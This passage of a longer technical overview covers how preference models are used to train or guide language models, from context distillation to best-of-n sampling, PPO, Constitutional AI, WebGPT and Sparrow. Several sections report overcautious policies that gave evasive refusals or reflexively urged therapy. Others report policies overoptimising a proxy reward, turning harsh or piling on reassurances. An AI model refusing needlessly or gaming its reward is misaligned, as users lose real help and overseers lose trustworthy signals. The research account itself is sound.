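To measure the prompt's effect, the researchers wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and checked which answer the model favoured. The prompt raised accuracy and made it rise faster with model size. It helped on questions about harm, even though none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Small models wrote worse Python code with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code.

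A prompt takes up space and computation at every query. These models could process 8,192 tokens at once, and the prompt left room for only about 1,500 tokens of other text. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

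where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training, which never sees $C$. Suppose the original model gives a polite next word a probability of 0.7 with the prompt, while the model in training gives it 0.2. If we lump all other words together, the loss is 0.58 nats, and it falls to zero once the second model also reaches 0.7.

Context distillation differs from fine-tuning on the 14 conversations themselves. If a model processes the numbers from 1 to 63, it predicts 64 next. If a developer fine-tunes it on that list, it learns that such lists are common, but it will not begin a new text with 64. Context distillation aims for the first behaviour. The researchers ran the model with 52 billion parameters on the prompt followed by other text, and stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely next tokens at each position. They then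 trained models of every size to match those probabilities. Because the smaller models learned from a stronger model, only the largest one gives a clean comparison between prompting and context distillation.

This is the paper's only comparison of an inference-time method with its trained counterpart. Contractors chatted with two models at a time and picked the more helpful and honest reply, and the prompt did slightly better than the trained version.

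| Opponent of the full prompt | Wins at 13 billion parameters | Wins at 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 46% | 46% |
| Prompt with a single conversation | 44% | 47% |

The distilled model did about as well as a model with one example conversation in its prompt. According to the paper's main text, contractors preferred the model with the full prompt to the distilled model about 53% of the time, a percentage point lower than the table implies. With either figure, the gap is close to the noise, since the researchers collected about 6,000 comparisons across 14 pairings of models, an average of 430 per pairing, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. They called the result weak evidence of a loss from distillation. The contractors were also not very discerning, preferring the largest model to one a quarter of its size only 55% of the time.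 The researchers attributed this to brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly.

The two methods mostly performed similarly on automatic tests. Both reduced toxic language by similar amounts, and both slightly lowered accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Training kept most of the prompt's benefit without the extra computation at each query, which is also the main attraction of fine-tuning on a preference model. But this doesn't show that fine-tuning on a preference model would also lose narrowly to guided decoding. Context distillation copies the prompted model, so at best it should roughly match it, whereas a policy trained on a preference model's scores does not have to copy best-of-n and could surpass it.

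Other researchers have since extended context distillation. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) used it to train a model to give final answers directly, based on answers that the model had first worked out step by step. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student model writes a response without the context and learns to match the probabilities of a teacher that has the context. Like PPO, this trains the model on text that it generates itself.

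### Preference models compared with imitation

Before 2021, it was unclear when a developer needed a preference model. The obvious alternative is imitation learning, which trains a language model only on good answers. Askell and colleagues compared how well the two methods identify the better of two answers. They trained one model to imitate the better answer in each pair and another to score it above the worse one, using the Bradley-Terry loss. On new pairs, they counted the answer with the higher average log-probability per token as the imitation model's choice, and the answer with the higher score as the preference model's choice.

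| Dataset | What the model must judge | Type | Better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to Summarize | Which of two summaries people preferred | Ranked | Preference model |
| HellaSwag | Which continuation of an event is most sensible | Ranked | Preference model |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | Ranked | Preference model |
| Code correctness | Whether a Python function passes its tests | Binary | Little difference |
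| Lambada | Whether the last word is right | Binary | Little difference |
| Four other ethics sets | Whether an action, claim or description fits | Binary | Little difference |

Learn to Summarize came from a 2020 OpenAI project, and Askell and colleagues used 64,000 of its pairs for training and 29,000 for testing. On the three ranked datasets, preference models were clearly more accurate than imitation learning, and their lead tended to grow with model size. Askell and colleagues attribute this to a dilemma in imitation learning when quality comes in degrees. The developer can train only on the very best answers, which leaves little data, or on many answers that merely beat a worse one, which teaches the model to be mediocre. A preference model can learn from a pair of mediocre answers because it needs only the difference between them. This dilemma doesn't arise when answers are simply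 right or wrong, because every right answer is worth imitating.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three ranked datasets, and one of them, HellaSwag, is debatable because it marks a single continuation as correct. The researchers counted it as ranked because the correct continuation is only the most sensible of the options. They admitted that the distinction between ranked and binary datasets can be unclear, since code either passes or fails its tests, but its quality is a matter of degree.

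The code result may also depend on the amount of training data. OpenAI researchers working on school mathematics problems that year found that a model trained to check solutions improved more with extra data than imitation did. Askell and colleagues noted that OpenAI had only thousands of problems, while their own models had trained on millions of Python files, which made imitation much harder to beat.

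### Choosing among samples

The paper's code and Lambada experiments directly test how well a preference model can improve a language model's output, using the preference model at decoding time. For each Python function in the test set, a language model wrote 100 versions. The researchers ranked them by preference score and calculated how often the best-ranked of $k$ versions would pass the function's tests. This is best-of-n sampling, evaluated by tests whose results don't depend on the preference score.

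They did not need to draw new samples for each value of $k$. If $a_i$ is 1 when the version ranked $i$th out of $N$ passes and 0 when it fails, the chance of success averaged over all groups of $k$ versions is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, \frac{\binom{N-i}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that version $i$ is in the group and no higher-ranked version is. Suppose there are three versions and only the one ranked second passes. The chance of success is 1/3 with $k = 1$, 1/3 with $k = 2$, and zero with $k = 3$, because the group then always includes the top-ranked version, which fails.

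Similarly, in the experiment, accuracy fell for some models as $k$, the number of programs to choose from, increased. Askell and colleagues called this a robustness failure. It is an early case of overoptimisation by best-of-n, and the evidence is unusually good because running the code measured the programs' true quality.

The researchers also tried a score for individual tokens. They trained a classifier $D(t)$ to estimate the probability that a person, and not a language model, had written token $t$. If people and the model write that token with probabilities $P(t)$ and $P_\theta(t)$, and both sources are equally common, an ideal classifier gives $D = P/(P + P_\theta)$. Rearranging this gives

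$$P(t) = \frac{D(t)}{1 - D(t)}\,P_\theta(t).$$

A token with $D = 0.75$ should therefore have three times the probability that the language model assigns it. This correction has the form of token-level guidance, with $\log \frac{D}{1-D}$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$, although the researchers used the corrected probabilities only to rank finished samples. Ranking by the classifier alone did worse than ranking by the language model's own probabilities, but combining the two could do better than the language model alone.

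### Pre-training on votes and reverted edits

Good human comparisons are expensive, so in the third study Askell and colleagues looked for a way to need fewer of them. They added a stage they called *preference model pre-training*, which drew on the millions of rough judgments of quality already on the internet. This stage came after ordinary language-model training and before training on the small dataset of interest.

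They built 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They scored each answer as $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 4, so it ranks above an unaccepted one with 3 upvotes, which scores 2. Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit comments with different numbers of upvotes. The last 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, with the restored text counted as better.

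The researchers then trained these models on small samples from seven datasets, including Learn to Summarize, HellaSwag and the ethics sets. With 500 comparisons, pre-training on the three sources together clearly raised average accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters, but it did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the number of labels OpenAI had needed for its style tasks, large models still gained, but less. The paper plots these gains but gives no average figures for them.

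The study does compare two ways of pre-training the preference model. The researchers got better results by turning each ranked pair into two yes-or-no judgments than by using the pairs directly, even though the model's later task was to learn a ranking. If answer A beat answer B, the model learned that the label "good" suited A better than "bad" did, and that "bad" suited B better than "good" did. Compared with pre-training on the ranked pairs, this raised accuracy by about 5% at 500 comparisons and 2% at 5,000.

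Askell and colleagues suspected that a detailed ranking learned from one website hinders learning when the next dataset ranks things differently. To test this, they gave 676 made-up symbols a random order, pre-trained models on versions of that order with more and more symbols swapped, and then trained each model on the original order. Pre-training on a heavily scrambled order was worse than no pre-training. Yes-or-no pre-training did about as well as pre-training on a moderately scrambled order, so it is a reasonable choice when nobody knows how well the two rankings will agree.

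A better preference model helps with both fine-tuning and guidance, so this study does not favour either. *WorldPM* (2025) extended the idea using forum data. Its additional pre-training improved later preference models by more than 5% on many subtasks, and larger models improved steadily on tests with objective answers. But it found no trend with scale on subjective evaluations, which matters for assistants because much of what people want from them is a question of taste.

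### From recognising good answers to writing them

Askell and colleagues studied preference models partly to predict how well reinforcement learning would work. They expected a policy to improve "roughly in proportion" to the preference model's abilities, because a policy trained on that model's rewards can learn only the distinctions the model makes. If language models struggle to learn which answers are good, they should also struggle to learn to write them. Since preference models improve so much with size on ranked tasks, policies trained against them might do the same and overtake policies trained by imitation. The researchers thought this logic would become "irrefutable" once preference models supplied the rewards.

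A preference model that cannot recognise good answers will make a poor reward, but one that recognises them well may still be hard to learn from. For example, if the toy answers about the blue sky scored 0, 0.01 and 0.02 instead of 0, 1 and 2, best-of-2 would do as well as before. But the tilted distribution with $\beta = 1$ would barely differ from the reference model, and its mean reward on the original scale would drop from 1.06 to 0.50.

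Here a developer could multiply the scores by 100, but rescaling doesn't help much if the scores are nearly equal for all the answers that the policy is likely to write and differ widely only for answers that almost never appear. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training is then slow, however accurately the preference model ranks answers. The time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the scores over the starting policy's answers. A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. For best-of-n, by contrast, they showed that a perfectly accurate preference model is always optimal.

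They also tested the claim on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They compressed its scores without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate preference model with a variance of 0.111. The learned preference models had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 but ranked at most 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. Less accurate models still raised the true reward faster than the perfect one. Across the runs, the gain after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial model with compressed scores. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where imperfect preference models could eventually lower the true reward.

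Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between the two uses in a larger set of preference models. In *RewardBench 2*, they measured the accuracy of 113 preference models and used each to pick the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Accuracy and best-of-16 performance had a correlation of 0.87. They also trained policies with PPO against 17 preference models. Weak preference models gave worse policies, but models with accuracy scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave policies of about the same quality. Some of the most accurate models did badly in PPO training because they came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts.

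So the expected proportionality holds better for best-of-n than for the reinforcement learning that Askell and colleagues had in mind. Reinforcement learning could still give better answers, even if its results are harder to predict. But the argument from recognition is no reason to prefer training, because best-of-n relies more directly on the same ability.

The case for training has to rest on other reasons, such as the compute needed for sampling or the limits of the original model. In the code experiments, even a perfect ranking could succeed only when at least one of the $k$ programs was correct. Reinforcement learning can make correct programs more common. That may be why Askell and colleagues called it the more powerful use of preference models, but they did not test it.

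## 2022 to 2026: Preference models train assistants, first on human and then on AI judgments

In April 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used PPO to train policies against preference models fitted to human choices, a step that Anthropic's 2021 study of preference models had not taken. They wanted a general assistant that was both helpful and harmless. The largest policy and the largest preference model each had 52 billion parameters.

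OpenAI was doing similar work on InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. Bai and colleagues write that OpenAI also used human comparisons and reinforcement learning, but added a stage of supervised training, used preference models of at most 6 billion parameters, and did not train for harmlessness.

### Three batches of comparisons

Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models, which gave two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any task they liked and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as the rejected one. Anthropic gave few instructions about what counted as helpful or harmful, and its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time.

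| Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Context-distilled model with best-of-n, usually n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

The largest batch of helpfulness data therefore came from decoding-time guidance. An early preference model picked out better responses, and crowdworkers' choices among those responses helped train a better preference model. This process was slow because the interface could not show a response until the model had finished all the samples. Anthropic raised the crowdworkers' pay after they pointed out the delay.

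The third batch came from a loop that ran roughly weekly for about five weeks. The researchers trained the best policy they could, let crowdworkers talk to it, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new preference model and a new policy. A preference model is least reliable at high scores, where it has seen few examples, and the trained policy's high-scoring responses supplied more of them. These responses were also harder to tell apart. The final preference model predicted 74% of the crowdworkers' choices in the first batch, 70% in the second and 67% in the third.

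To test whether the weekly retraining loop helped, Bai and colleagues trained one policy using 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and another using about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The researchers concluded that online training works, but a third of the second policy's data came from best-of-n sampling. The better responses collected that way could explain some or all of the gain, without any weekly retraining.

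### Reward grows with the square root of KL

Anthropic barely penalised its policies for drifting. It set $\beta$ to 0.001, whereas OpenAI used 0.03 and 0.1 for summaries in 2019, although the two companies scaled their rewards differently. Since the KL divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1 points of preference score. With a gap of 0.1 points between two responses, people would choose the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

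During much of training, the preference score rose almost in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in score took about four times as many nats of divergence. The researchers explained this by noting that KL is at its minimum, zero, when the policy equals the reference model, so a small change of size $\delta$ raises it by about $\delta^2$ nats. The reward is generally not at a maximum there, so it changes in proportion to $\delta$, and therefore to the square root of the KL divergence.

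The tilted distribution shows the same thing more precisely. If $V$ is the variance of the scores under the reference model and $\beta$ is large, then

$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{V}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{V}{2\beta^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{gain} \approx \sqrt{2V \cdot \mathrm{KL}}.$$

In the toy case of the blue sky, $V$ is 0.45. At a KL of 0.30 nats, the formula predicts a gain of 0.52, and the true gain is 0.56. Raising KL from 0.30 to 1.06 nats multiplies its square root by 1.89 and the gain by 1.93, so the relation holds well even though $\beta$ is no longer large.

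Best-of-n behaves similarly. If scores are normally distributed with variance $V$, the best of $n$ samples beats the average by about $\sqrt{2V \log n}$ when $n$ is large, and its KL is roughly $\log n$. Bai and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might change a policy in ways that "behave very similarly to simply rejection sampling from the initial distribution". They also wondered whether the linear region could distinguish teaching a model new skills from making it favour some of the responses it could already write.

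They offered this as a conjecture. If it is right, then early in training the two uses of a preference model differ mainly in who runs the computation and when. Later, the policy can move much further from the original model than sampling can, since best-of-64 moves a model by at most about 3.2 nats.

The linear relation concerns the preference model's score, and people's opinions improved less than that score did. The researchers split their data in half, trained a preference model on each half, then used one to train a policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores, a sign of overoptimisation. In the weekly loop, crowdworkers' preferences also improved less than the preference model predicted. Much of that gap arose because their real conversations differed from the prompts used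 to measure the score.

### Small models lost other abilities and large ones gained

Bai and colleagues checked whether this training made the models worse at other tasks by running seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. Small models did worse after reinforcement learning, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no examples, and about as well as before when it contained some. However, even large models lost accuracy on trivia questions.

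Programming showed the same pattern with size. The researchers took models already trained on Python code and applied their usual reinforcement learning, which included hardly any code. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, small models got worse and large ones improved modestly. Prompting the original model with a few sample conversations, including coding examples, helped more.

Size may not fully explain the result. Almost all the comparisons involved responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so the preference model was trained on little text like that of a small policy. Smaller policies were also harder to train stably. A small model might have had a smaller alignment tax if its preference model had been trained on comparisons of its own responses.

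### Best-of-64 and the trained assistant

In an appendix to the April paper, the researchers tested best-of-n as a way of answering users. They sampled 1, 4, 16 or 64 responses from the context-distilled model with 52 billion parameters and returned the one that scored highest on an equally large preference model trained only on helpfulness. They converted crowdworkers' choices into Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. Results clearly improved with more samples, all the way to 64, so selection wasn't yet doing the harm that Anthropic had seen with some models in its 2021 code experiments.

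Bai and colleagues wrote that "very roughly and heuristically" their models fine-tuned online seemed to do about as well as best-of-64 or better. They were right to be cautious, because they had trained the context-distilled model and the preference model for the best-of-n test at an earlier stage, with different data and settings. The online models benefited from later comparisons, including those collected with best-of-n. If they were better, that may be partly due to the preference model used to train them.

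The ratings also came from different experiments. An Elo rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the same set of comparisons, and the researchers expected that their crowdworkers had become better judges over the project. They also did not equalise compute. When crowdworkers compared best-of-n sampling with an ordinary model, they saw neither response until both were complete, which made the tests fairer by removing the ordinary model's speed advantage.

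If the estimate is right, a trained policy does about as well with one sample as an untuned model does with 64 samples and 64 scorings. It also means that sampling from an untuned model, with an early preference model, came close to the result of a much more complicated training programme. Anthropic could have settled the comparison by asking crowdworkers to compare the final policy directly with best-of-64 sampling using the final preference model, but it reported no such test.

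### Constitutional AI: one prompt from start to finish

The harmlessness data taught the preference model what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a bad request, because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at each turn. A reply like "I can't answer that" was easy to learn and scored well. Some early policies also told users to seek therapy or professional help at the slightest sign of distress.

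In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with AI feedback, meaning comparisons made by a language model that follows written principles. The researchers called these principles a constitution. They used 16 principles for rewriting answers and another 16 for comparing them, and admitted choosing them in a fairly ad hoc way.

One of their example prompts asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. They began with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, and it offered some tips. They then asked the model to criticise its answer under a randomly drawn principle and rewrite it. The first critique was that the answer gave practical advice on committing a crime. The first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks and assistance programmes.

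Three more rounds changed little. In the second critique, the model called the revised answer "perfect", and in the fourth it said that talk of the law might be too intense for young children, presumably because it had drawn the principle about children. This was fairly typical, as Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. In large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well.

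Up to this point, the model's weights had not changed. The researchers repeated the procedure on 182,831 prompts intended to provoke harm, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model had generated the rest. Four revisions per prompt gave about 731,000 revised answers. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on these, together with about 271,000 answers to ordinary requests to keep it helpful. Like context distillation, this fine-tuning trains the results of a slower procedure into the weights, so the new model can write something like the revised answer straight away.

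The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, both answers and one of the 16 comparison principles. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers took the probabilities that the feedback model assigned to the options "(A)" and "(B)" and rescaled them to add up to 1.

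The paper prints no pair of answers for the grocery prompt, so suppose that answer A mentions food banks and answer B only refuses. If the feedback model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.6 and "(B)" 0.2, the label for A is $p = 0.75$. The loss for the preference model is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B).$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For a single comparison, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, or $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the label is 0.75, the loss is therefore lowest when the two scores differ by 1.10, but if the label is 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, without limit on the gap.

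Bai and colleagues also tried letting the feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing. This made it more accurate, but it then gave one option a probability near 1, and policies trained on such labels gave extreme responses. Restricting the labels to between 40% and 60%, which corresponds to a gap of at most 0.41 between the two responses' scores, led to better behaviour. With a smaller gap, PPO gains less from making a safe answer even more emphatic, which helps to explain the improvement. Best-of-n would probably have been affected much less, because it uses only the order of the scores.

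The researchers trained the final preference model on one AI comparison for each of the 182,831 harmful prompts, plus 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. They then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model against this preference model, with the same settings as in April and about 965,000 additional prompts written by a language model. When asked about the grocery store, the resulting policy declined, explained that theft can harm employees and customers, and suggested assistance programmes or a job. A policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness replied, "I'm sorry. I won't respond".

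### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers compared 24 versions of these models, making 10,274 comparisons of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness. They judged the policies trained on AI feedback significantly more harmless than both the policy trained on human harmlessness labels and the model trained only on revisions. The policies trained on AI feedback lost little helpfulness. Letting the feedback model reason before judging made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

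This does not show that AI feedback was more accurate than human feedback, because the human-feedback policy was trained to a different standard from the one used in the new tests. In those tests, crowdworkers were told to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels came from an earlier period, without that instruction, and Bai and colleagues suspected that those labels had rewarded evasiveness. The human-feedback policy also started from a plain pretrained model, while the AI-feedback policies started from the model trained on revisions.

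This reading fits a separate test on 438 pairs of answers, in which language models of up to 52 billion parameters did not quite match preference models trained on human labels, though they improved with size and with written reasoning. The constitution did clearly make the standard easier to change. The researchers could add a principle against preachy or accusatory answers and have the feedback model relabel the data, whereas with human feedback they would have had to collect new labels.

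When trained for too long, some policies became harsh or ended most replies to provocative prompts with reassurances like "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues recognised this as the familiar problem of overoptimisation.

Their baselines include neither best-of-n nor any form of guided decoding. The natural baseline would have been to sample 16 answers from the model trained on revisions and return the one that the final preference model scored highest. Reinforcement learning improved on that model, but without this baseline we can't tell how much of the improvement required it. The baseline would also have helped show where the reassurances came from. If the preference model overrated them, best-of-16 would have picked them whenever they appeared, but it couldn't have made them more common among the samples.

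One disadvantage of fine-tuning is that it needs fresh labels as the policy changes. Bai and colleagues pointed out that an AI feedback model could supply these labels automatically.

### Later tests of AI feedback against human feedback

In 2024, Lee and colleagues more directly compared policies trained on AI feedback with policies trained on human feedback. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), an overview of the field, human judges showed no statistically significant preference between the two for summaries or helpful dialogue, but rated the AI-feedback policies as more harmless. The overview also mentions findings that AI feedback sometimes made answers less correct, and a proposal to address this by combining it with human feedback.

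The same overview describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise, high-bias. Collecting more labels reduces noise but not bias. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A thousand human labels will usually give an estimate within about 3 percentage points of that share, and more labels will improve it. If an AI judge picks B 90% of the time because B is longer, a million of its labels will only reinforce the preference model's higher score for B.

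Researchers have therefore looked for ways to correct a large set of AI labels with a small set of careful human ones. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites work proving that, under certain conditions, this correction recovers people's actual preferences.

A language model judge can also replace the preference model, scoring each answer against the written standard during training and passing the score straight to PPO. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of models for programming, cites experiments in which this worked better than first fitting a preference model to the judge's labels, and suggests that the fitted model may distort the judge's scores. The drawback is that a large judge has to process every answer the policy generates in training, when a smaller preference model might have been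 enough.

A written standard can also be broken into parts. The overview of reinforcement learning describes a 2024 method that trains small preference models for separate principles, such as avoiding toxicity and being factual, and combines their scores into one reward. A developer can then adjust how much each principle counts. With best-of-n, the new weights would apply to the next query, but a policy fine-tuned on the old weights would normally need more training.

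### Anthropic's constitution in 2026

Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a much longer document. People outside the company first saw it in late 2025, when Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, to reproduce a long description of its values. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that the text was not in the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company used it in training. Anthropic published the full version in January 2026. It has more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times as many as the published system prompt for that model.

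*Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the document, explains that the company uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude writes material that helps later models learn the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, and responses that fit its values. Claude also ranks possible responses. The responses and rankings resemble the revisions and AI comparisons of 2022, but Anthropic doesn't specify in the announcement whether it still fits a preference model to the rankings, or how it divides the work between supervised training and reinforcement learning. The announcement includes no experiment comparing the trained model with one that only has the constitution in its prompt, or with one that uses the rankings to choose among samples.

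The reasons for the new format bear on the choice between training and guidance. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) argue in *Claude's Constitution* that training even a narrow behaviour can have broad effects on a model. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that isn't in the person's interest. They worry that a model trained on such a rule may learn that it cares more about covering itself than about helping. Anthropic's early policies of 2022 had learned something very close to this rule and constantly advised people to seek therapy. Because of this risk, the new document mostly explains the company's reasons and keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes cases.

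If this is right, a mistake in the preference data can do more damage through fine-tuning than through guided decoding. A preference model that overrates advice to see a therapist would make best-of-n give that advice too often, but it would leave the underlying language model unchanged. The same spillover could be useful, since a model that learns a good reason for one answer may apply it to questions that no comparison covered. Askell and colleagues present this as their current understanding of how training generalises.

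## 2021 to 2026: Reinforcement learning against best-of-n on the same preference model

Anthropic roughly estimated that its trained assistants matched best-of-64, but the systems it compared used different preference models. OpenAI had run a cleaner test in December 2021, using the same base model and preference model for both methods, and best-of-n performed better.

### WebGPT: best-of-64 did better than PPO

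*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, to answer questions by browsing the web. The model searched with Bing, followed links, quoted passages and wrote a paragraph-length answer with references. Most questions came from ELI5, a dataset taken from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations of browsing. They then trained a preference model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. They used this model to fine-tune the imitation model by PPO with a KL penalty. They also used it for best-of-n, to select the best of 4, 16 or 64 attempts by the imitation model, each with its own browsing.

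At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, people preferred best-of-64 to the imitation model 68% of the time, and the PPO model to the imitation model 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to gains of 0.75 and 0.32 points, so best-of-64 should beat the PPO model about 61% of the time. Combining PPO with best-of-n added little to best-of-n alone, so OpenAI left PPO out of its final system. People preferred that system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

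Nakano and colleagues suggested four reasons for the result. The simplest is that best-of-64 uses far more compute per question. It also suits web browsing, because the model can visit many more sites and then judge what it found. The preference model may have been harder for best-of-n to exploit than for PPO, since most of its training data came from imitation and best-of-n policies. Finally, best-of-n doesn't need the tuning that PPO does.

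The researchers also tuned the imitation model's sampling temperature and number of training passes, which closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and PPO. With a less carefully tuned baseline, PPO would have looked considerably more useful than it was.

Best-of-64 gave better answers than PPO but used much more compute per question. The PPO run was surprisingly short, at 18 rounds of 65,536 actions each, or about 1.2 million in total, where an action is a browsing command or a piece of an answer. If one attempt at a question takes 40 actions, best-of-64 needs 2,520 extra actions per question and reaches 1.2 million after about 470 questions. Even if each training action took ten times as much compute, PPO would use less compute overall after about 4,700 questions, which a busy service would reach quickly.

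To explain why combining PPO with best-of-n added so little, Nakano and colleagues pointed out that both methods exploit the same preference model, and that PPO makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 answers is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If PPO raised the mean by half a standard deviation but also shrank the spread by a fifth, the best of 64 would score about the same as before.

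### Sparrow: training and reranking together

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (September 2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at Google's DeepMind tested both methods on Sparrow, a dialogue agent that could search the web for evidence. They built Sparrow from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained a preference model on people's choices between responses, and a second model to estimate whether Sparrow had broken any of 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice.

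At decoding time, Sparrow generated eight responses, four with search results and four without, and returned the one with the best combined score from the two models. This is best-of-8, which DeepMind called reranking. For training, the researchers used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called advantage actor-critic instead of PPO. They started from a supervised model that had learned to imitate responses people liked, and updated only its top layers.

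The two methods maximised slightly different scores. Reranking multiplied a preference term by the geometric mean of the probabilities of following each rule, while training added the preference score to the ordinary average of the rule scores. If a response is certain to follow all 23 rules, reducing its chance of following one of them to 1% lowers the geometric mean by 18% but the ordinary average by 4%. Training also rescaled the scores and rewarded concise answers, so the comparison is less exact than WebGPT's.

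Reranking increased how often people preferred the responses of the prompted, supervised and reinforcement-learning models. Sparrow did best overall with both reinforcement learning and reranking. People who tried to make this version break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Reinforcement learning may be especially useful against such attempts, because reranking cannot help if all eight candidates break the rule.

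The paper gives more detailed figures for factual questions. When the model supplied evidence with an answer, raters checked whether the answer was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. Multiplying the share of these answers that passed both checks by how often the model supplied evidence gives the share of all factual turns with a plausible, supported answer.

| Version | Supported and plausible, when evidence given | Evidence given | Share of all factual turns |
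|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no reranking | 57% | 84% | 48% |
| Prompted, no reranking | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-2 | 68% | 87% | 59% |
| Prompted, best-of-8 | 71% | 88% | 62% |
| Supervised, best-of-8 | 76% | 91% | 69% |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-8 | 78% | 84% | 66% |

Glaese and colleagues highlighted the 78%, but the supervised model with best-of-8 gave a larger number of well-supported answers overall because it supplied evidence more often. The difference between 76% and 78% is also well within the noise. On this measure, reinforcement learning added little once the model had eight candidates to choose from, much as in WebGPT.

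Even the basic reinforcement learning version chose between one response with evidence and one without, so there is no result for reinforcement learning alone. That version scored 68% on the evidence ratings, compared with 76% for the supervised model with best-of-8. But these ratings leave out much of what the training was meant to improve, including resistance to provocation.

### A gold model in place of people

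WebGPT and Sparrow each tested only a few settings, because human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues could test many more with their gold model, a 6-billion-parameter preference model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy preference models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs.

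They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been trained on human demonstrations. PPO had no KL penalty except in one experiment.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers could measure this closely enough to fit formulas. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, they found

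$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

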